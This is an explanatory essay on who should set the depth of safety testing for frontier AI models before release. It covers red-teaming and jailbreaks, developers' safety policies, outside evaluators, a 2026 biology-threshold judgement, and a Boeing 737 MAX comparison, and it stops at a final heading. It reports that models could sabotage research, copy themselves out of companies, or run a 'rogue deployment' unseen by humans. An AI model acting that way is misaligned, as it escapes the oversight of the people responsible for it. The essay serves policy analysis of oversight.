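# Who should decide how much safety testing a frontier AI model gets before release

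## What "how much testing" means and who can decide it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before release, staff at the company that trained the model (the developer) and sometimes outsiders test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people running it. Testers can always run another trial or try another trick, so someone has to decide how much testing is enough.

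So far, the developer has mostly decided how much testing a model gets. The other candidates are a regulator, independent experts, and the people the model could harm. Which of them should decide depends a good deal on what "how much testing" covers beyond the number of days.

### What testers do

Most testing before release starts with capability tests. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and count how often it succeeds. The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that these scores measure what a model can do, which is not the same as the risk it poses. A score can also be too low if testers give the model fewer attempts, less computing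 time or worse tools than its users will have, because they will miss abilities that those users find. Drawing out everything a model can do is called elicitation.

Tests of safeguards check whether the protections around those abilities hold. These protections include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and using separate programs, called classifiers, to screen what users send and what the model returns. Red-teaming is more open-ended. People try to make the model misbehave, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into complying with requests it should refuse. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill. Ziosi and colleagues report that red-teaming regularly misses failures before release, and they point to a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

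Human-uplift studies come closest to measuring the risks people worry about. Researchers give some participants the model, give others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one. These studies are slow and expensive, need many qualified participants, and can create risks themselves in fields close to national security. Companies often neglect them, even when assessing the risk of cyberattacks.

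External evaluators, who are at least in principle independent of the developer, do some of this work. OpenAI divides its outside testing into independent evaluations of particular risks, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model directly.

### Why "tested for a month" says little

Testing depth is the amount of evidence testers gather before release, and it has several dimensions. For example, the developers of two hypothetical models might both announce a month of testing.

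| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 days | 30 days |
| Trials of each dangerous task | 300 | 30,000 |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control |
| Elicitation | Standard prompts | Specialists retrain the model on dangerous material and build tools for it |
| Access | The finished product, safeguards on | Versions without safeguards, the model's internal workings, the developer's own test results |

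Suppose neither model does the dangerous thing in any trial. By a rule of thumb from medical statistics, after 300 clean, independent trials we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. After 30,000, we can be equally confident that it is below about 1 in 10,000. Model A's safeguards may also have hidden an ability that a determined user would uncover, and its month of testing produced no evidence about cyberattacks.

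Real testing arrangements differ in how much time, information and access outside evaluators get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate time from the other two in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and the chance to retrain the model on chosen data. White-box access is full access to the model. Evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in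 2025, had about a week.

Deeper testing carries risks and can be expensive. Wider access makes it more likely that trade secrets or the model itself will leak, and during a longer evaluation the developer may change the model so much that the public gets a different version from the one tested. One evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

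Because depth has many parts, a developer can promise deeper testing without committing to much. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

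### Five decisions that can sit in different hands

Before settling how deep testing should go, someone has to set the trigger, the condition that makes a model subject to testing or to deeper testing. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but recommend it as a first filter, since developers can measure it early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone and describes triggers based on test results as promising, despite practical problems such as having to test a model to find out whether it needs testing.

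Risk tolerance is the level of risk the decision-maker will accept. Older industries put numbers on it. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Frontier AI has no comparable standard. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but no single accepted set existed by January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

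Once the tests are done, someone must judge whether the evidence meets the tolerance. This judgement is separate from the release decision, which is whether to release the model, delay it or block it. Different people may be responsible for each. A safety institute might find the evidence inadequate but have no power to stop the release. A minister with that power might have only the developer's own report to go on.

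### Values and evidence

How much risk is acceptable is a question of values. Koessler and colleagues break it into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how cautious to be when all of this is uncertain. It is a technical question what evidence would show that a model stays within the acceptable level of risk. One simple way to divide the work would be for the public or its representatives to answer the question of values and for specialists to answer the technical one.

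Keeping the estimate of risk separate from the decision about how much risk is acceptable is a good ideal, but it is hard to do. A company that sees its risk estimate before setting a limit has an incentive to judge the estimate acceptable. Setting the limit first removes that incentive but gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain enough to make that possible. Technical choices also involve value judgments. A statistician who chooses 95% confidence is deciding how often it is tolerable to be wrong, which should depend on whether an error would lose money or kill people.

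A capability threshold such as "the model must not give a novice serious help with a pathogen" reads like a technical specification, but it also reflects a decision about acceptable harm, usually made without stating a probability. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply these thresholds inconsistently. Some would stop or withhold a model that crosses one, while others would add the next layer of safeguards. Many include no safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities or safeguards fail. Companies also tend to assess each risk separately, and their frameworks seldom explain how to add the risks up.

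Many developers consider only how much risk a new model adds to some baseline. One compares the model with human performance, another with its own previous model, and another with a competitor's. Risk can accumulate as the baseline moves. If every release may carry 10 percent more risk than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, though no single increase looks alarming. Aviation avoids this because one authority, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer. That is a strong reason for a common risk tolerance in AI too, though it leaves open who should set it.

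### Four answers and the case for each

Under a developer-set approach, the company decides how thoroughly to test its model. The argument for this is that the developer knows the model better than outsiders do. Its engineers built the model, have its earlier versions, see how people use it, and can test it every day from the start of training without sharing confidential information outside the company. An outsider with a week of access is still learning how the model behaves when the week ends. But the company also wants to release the model, and delay costs it money.

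A regulator-set approach gives the choice to a public authority. The argument for this is accountability. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer, so whoever accepts that risk should answer to them. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define limits on risk. Governments also hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points that no AI company has. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, argued early on in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. But a regulator that cannot check a developer's risk estimates will end up approving them, and checking them takes a lot of expertise.

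In an expert-set approach, independent specialists decide how deeply to test a model because they have the relevant expertise. Elicitation takes skill, and people who practise it on many companies' models will notice what one company's staff have stopped seeing. The weakness of this approach is that the specialists may not be fully independent. In early audits of AI systems, the developer often chose the assessor, paid for the work and defined its scope. Even careful evaluators face pressure to accommodate developers. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, ran an exercise with four large developers in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any of the developers could have withdrawn silently partway through, and that METR's need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

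In the fourth approach, which is stakeholder-informed, whoever sets the depth of testing uses evidence of how much risk the affected population will accept. That population is everyone the model could harm, including people who never use it. The argument for this approach is that people should consent to the risks they bear, and nobody can opt out of the risk from a dangerous model on sale the way a patient can refuse a risky operation. Other fields already use consent and public consultation to help decide what risk is acceptable, but there is little sign of either in AI so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. Billions of people cannot each give formal consent, and most have no view on how many trials a test needs, but they can provide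 evidence of how much risk they would tolerate. Someone else must then use that evidence to decide how deep the testing goes.

### Testing before release may come too late

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published in January 2025, argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities well before release, and at the latest before widespread internal use. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A test that begins after staff have started using the model can't prevent harm already done with it. Taking a public model offline doesn't end the risk of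 theft, because a trained model remains worth stealing for as long as it exists. METR still considers testing before release likely to be necessary.

The objection has become stronger since then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Because those models help to build the next ones, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) places internal use "upstream" of release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

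In early 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on a schedule not tied to any release. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected agents to become able to do so within months.

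One response is to require testing before a developer uses a model internally, rather than only before release. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, at first 10 and later perhaps 90. The filing matters as much as the wait, because without some duty of that kind, a regulator or an outside expert may not learn that a model exists until the developer announces it. By then, the developer has already decided how much testing was enough for its own use.

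## AI companies setting their own testing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy explaining how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Twelve companies had such a policy by the time METR compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

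Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote their own safety policy and can rewrite it. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. All three policies deal with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or AI research that speeds up beyond anyone's control.

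### When a company has to test

The first versions tied testing to fixed multiples of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A company that doubles its computing power and makes its training twice as efficient raises effective compute fourfold. All three companies have since dropped the fixed multiples.

| | First version | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
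| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | A report on all its public models every three to six months, with extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" one |
| OpenAI | Every twofold rise in effective compute | Each new frontier model, and updates that might cross a danger threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of further training | Throughout a model's life, on a schedule the company sets |

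Anthropic had a decent reason to extend its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024. In the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) disclosed both lapses and concluded that the three-month deadline had pushed its staff to run tests often instead of running them well.

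The same revision also removed Anthropic's promises to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the point of danger. Anthropic promised instead to match the effort it would expect from an adversary, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer.

That may be right, but it makes the policy harder to check. An auditor with the training records could work out whether effective compute had quadrupled, but Anthropic decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than the last.

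### What counts as enough

None of the three policies sets a required number of days or trials for testing. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which describe what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, but a new model normally gets a system card, a shorter document with its test results.

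Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model reaches High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then checks the results through slower work by specialists. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

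*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the clearer structure of the 2025 version but objected that it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. OpenAI could therefore judge its safeguards sufficient on weak evidence and still meet its own standard.

Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra protections, and runs early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. The April 2026 update added a second kind of capability level and a stricter security standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes these changes as improvements but finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement.

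A company that chooses its own tests also chooses which risks to leave out. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". OpenAI wrote that document to show how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe, so regulation seems to have led the company to resume tracking a risk it had dropped on its own.

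### Who signs off

At Anthropic, staff specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

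OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI says its leadership decides after the group makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind also makes the decision internally and, according to its own summary, involves outsiders "where required or appropriate".

Anthropic goes furthest in providing for outside review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete Risk Report and can publish criticism of it as long as they reveal no confidential information. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously.

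But the policy requires outside review in only two situations. One is when the trust asks for it. The other is when a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the report is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't assess its conclusions. If Anthropic judges that no model has that ability, even heavy redactions don't trigger a review.

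### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it said, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

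Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every serious competitor has strong protections and Anthropic needs time to match them. In other circumstances, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Those include a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut testing is greatest.

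OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something like it.

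The conditions on OpenAI's clause are useful, but "more protective than the rival" is an easy standard to meet if the rival has almost no protections, and OpenAI makes the comparison itself. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell how careful its competitors are.

### How much testing models have actually had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Its sources were eight people familiar with the testing. GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through six months of tests, and one person who worked on those tests said some dangerous abilities turned up only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

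Both accounts could be accurate. A computer can run thousands of trials overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have produced more data than a month in 2023. Automation helps much less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to test for, the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4.

After Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September 2026, readers could see from the outside evaluator METR's report (METR, 2026) that it had used the model for 10 business days but based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Later that month, METR had another 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. METR (2026) wrote that this work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

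More testing time would not have solved every problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR needed harder tasks to do that, but these take time to build and would have to be ready before the next model arrived.

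The evaluators also depend on the developer for permission to publish. METR does these evaluations without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic can review and edit the summaries before METR signs off on them. In autumn 2026, METR had much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

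*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, graded twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how each company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none had quantified the risk they would tolerate or said clearly what would make them stop development.

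These grades assess companies' written policies, and a company could test more or less carefully than its policy requires. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest version. Still, an outsider can only hold a company to what it has promised, and the low scores mean that the promises were vague.

### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is open only to organisations that apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Before the release, Anthropic had to judge whether the model had crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds.

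A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treated its recent models as having reached that level. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can take the place of a leading specialist in developing a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's policy describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. With only the AI of 2023, that team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists to develop the weapon.

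Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic gave people demanding research tasks and had graders assess the reports they wrote with Mythos 5.2's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so.

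Other results showed weaknesses in the model's work. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, and it overestimated how original its small variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It therefore decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

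Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these system cards in detail, agreed with the decision. He thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have pushed the model past the threshold. But he wanted to know what score would have crossed it, and he doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump: "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

The results give some support to his doubt. The scores were low mostly because of poor judgement, and feasibility might jump if a later model or a clever user found a way around that weakness. The teams also had problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model, so better tools might improve the results without a new model. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close 3 out of 10 is to the threshold.

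Anthropic was also uncertain about its earlier judgements. In June 2026, it found that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. In 2025 the equivalent threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The new one covers models that can replace a scarce expert, which is a harder test to meet. Anthropic's June description of Mythos 5 comes close to that of a model that had crossed the 2025 threshold.

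Anthropic says the new definition better matches the threat it worries about. That is plausible, since a shortage of experts may well be what prevents most attacks. But the company changed the standard shortly before applying it to a borderline case, and no outsider had to approve the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists revisions to two thresholds since the previous report, one for new weapons and one for automated AI research.

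Mowshowitz thought that Mythos 5.2 should have triggered Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but Anthropic disagreed. The threshold requires overall AI progress to run at double its earlier pace. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In July, however, the company had clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Crossing the threshold can make outside review compulsory, so Anthropic's judgement of its own model helped decide whether anyone else had to check its work.

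If the model had crossed the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic could still have released it, but the company's policy would have required it to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. The public version of the model already had strong biology safeguards. A mistaken judgement about the threshold would therefore probably have done less harm than under a policy that relied on the threshold alone.

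### Whether developers should decide

The evidence from 2026 supports the claim that developers know their models best. Even METR, one of the most experienced outside evaluators, relied on Anthropic's own data to assess Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could also organise a biology exercise with specialist teams and compare the results with those of its previous models, which an outsider with 10 days could hardly do. This is a good reason for developers to run most of the tests and hand over what they find, but a weaker reason to let them decide what result is good enough, because they also want to sell the model.

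Developers can also act faster than most regulators could. On 30 November 2026, three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But Anthropic can end the pause as easily as it began it, and the same freedom allowed the company to issue five versions of its policy between February and July.

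A good policy at one company can spread to others, as Anthropic's did. According to GovAI, these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competition can also spread weaker policies. Each of the three companies has, at some point since 2025, made part of its commitments depend on what rivals do, and a company that expects its competitors to use such a clause has more reason to use its own.

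Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is adequate. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do this by voluntary agreement until governments set up a system. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he proposes principles for legislation.

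## The Boeing 737 MAX and hazard ratings set by the maker

Anthropic defines its own danger thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. In American aviation, committees of specialists and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decide how rare each class of failure must be, while the manufacturer proposes which class a failure belongs in. On the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, Boeing put failures of a new flight-control function in too mild a class. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

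### How severity decides the depth of analysis

Engineers ask what would happen if each of an aircraft's functions failed or did something the pilots had not asked for. They then place each failure in one of four classes.

| Class | Effect on the flight | Tolerated rate per flight-hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
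| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | A |

The definitions come from SAE International, an engineering society. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, reproduces them, but it gives one in 10 million as the limit for major failures, when that is normally the limit for hazardous ones.

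European guidance explains where the strictest number came from. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore wanted system failures to cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight-hours. They arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and dividing the target equally among them gives a limit of one in a billion flight-hours for each.

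No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so most of the evidence has to come from analysis, and the hazard rating determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. Hazardous and catastrophic ratings require two analyses that a major rating does not. Engineers work out what the failure of each part would cause, and they work backwards from the accident to find every combination of faults that could produce it.

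The class also sets how thoroughly the manufacturer must test the software. Under the industry's software standard, DO-178C, tests at level C must run every statement in the code at least once. At level B, tests must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A, testers must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Moving a failure down one class therefore lets it happen 100 times as often and reduces the testing required.

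### Boeing staff acting for the FAA

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to private companies. Since 2009, Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization, under which it selects some of its own employees to inspect parts, oversee tests and decide whether designs comply with the rules. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them. A 2011 government audit found that company employees acting for the FAA had made about 90 percent of the compliance decisions for one manufacturer's new aircraft.

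After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review how it had certified the MAX. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA first delegated about 40 percent of the project's certification plans to Boeing. It later delegated more, including the safety documents for the new flight-control function, which it had originally kept.

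About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of airliner. The FAA still issued the final certificate, so a public agency made the release decision, but it relied heavily on what Boeing's staff had found.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS helped the MAX meet the FAA's handling rules. According to KNKT, it also made the aircraft feel so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

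In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to see what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated the failure "major" in normal flight.

Boeing's simulation reproduced the movement of the tail but left out the faulty sensor that could cause it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) points out that a faulty sensor would also have set off several false warnings in the cockpit, which Boeing's test pilots did not have to deal with.

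Because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not have to trace which faults could set off MCAS by mistake. One such fault was a single bad sensor. The MAX had two sensors measuring its angle to the air, but MCAS acted on a high reading from either one without comparing them. KNKT concluded that the analysis Boeing had skipped could have exposed this weakness.

Boeing did rate an MCAS failure hazardous outside the normal range of flight, which carried a stricter limit of one failure in 10 million hours. It met that limit by assuming that the aircraft would be in those conditions only one-thousandth of the time, so a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would be acceptable. The JATR team objected that this was not standard practice and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

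In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing changed MCAS to improve how the MAX behaved close to a stall at low speed. The software could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major", reasoning that a failure at high speed was more dangerous and that the limit there had hardly changed.

It isn't clear how well Boeing checked this. KNKT reports in one passage that Boeing's pilots tried the new low-speed limit in the simulator and rated the failure minor, but finds in another that they never simulated the full 2.5 degrees.

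Boeing did not update its formal safety assessment after the change, and the certification plans it had given the FAA still described the weaker version of MCAS. Some FAA staff had heard briefings on MCAS, but the JATR team concluded that they would not have learned from Boeing's certification documents how far the system could move the tail. At about the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't fully understand the system either.

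### Four seconds to react

The "major" rating depended on pilots dealing with the failure quickly. Boeing assumed that they would notice the nose dropping, pull back on the controls and immediately readjust the stabiliser, then follow a memorised emergency procedure if the problem continued. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would shift by just over one degree before the pilots responded. If they did not respond, it could move for about nine seconds in total.

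Boeing also considered repeated MCAS activations. It judged these no worse than a single activation because it assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next began.

The JATR team found no studies to support the four-second figure. The FAA had written the guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the three-second part was decades old. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

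Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS was wrong, but it used assumptions that the FAA had accepted for years. An FAA engineer using the same guidance might also have rated the failure as major.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air MAX flying to Jakarta read about 20 degrees too high. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand that the stabiliser was moving by itself. They then switched off its electric motor and landed safely, but they left the most serious symptoms out of their report.

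The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. A stall warning shook the captain's controls, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected it, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. During one six-minute stretch it activated more than 20 times, until the pilots stopped fully correcting it. They eventually pulled on the controls with 103 pounds of force, when certification rules allow no more than 75, even briefly. All 189 people on board died.

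Boeing was not the only one to make mistakes. KNKT found that a maintenance team had fitted the misaligned sensor and that the two pilots had coordinated poorly. But an airliner should be able to fly safely with one bad sensor.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. NTSB investigators think a bird probably knocked off part of the sensor. Boeing had already told airlines about MCAS, and flight data suggest that the pilots switched off the stabiliser's motor. But the nose was still trimmed downwards, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The motor appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down one last time. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that the Ethiopian authorities named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause.

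### Why the strict limits did not help

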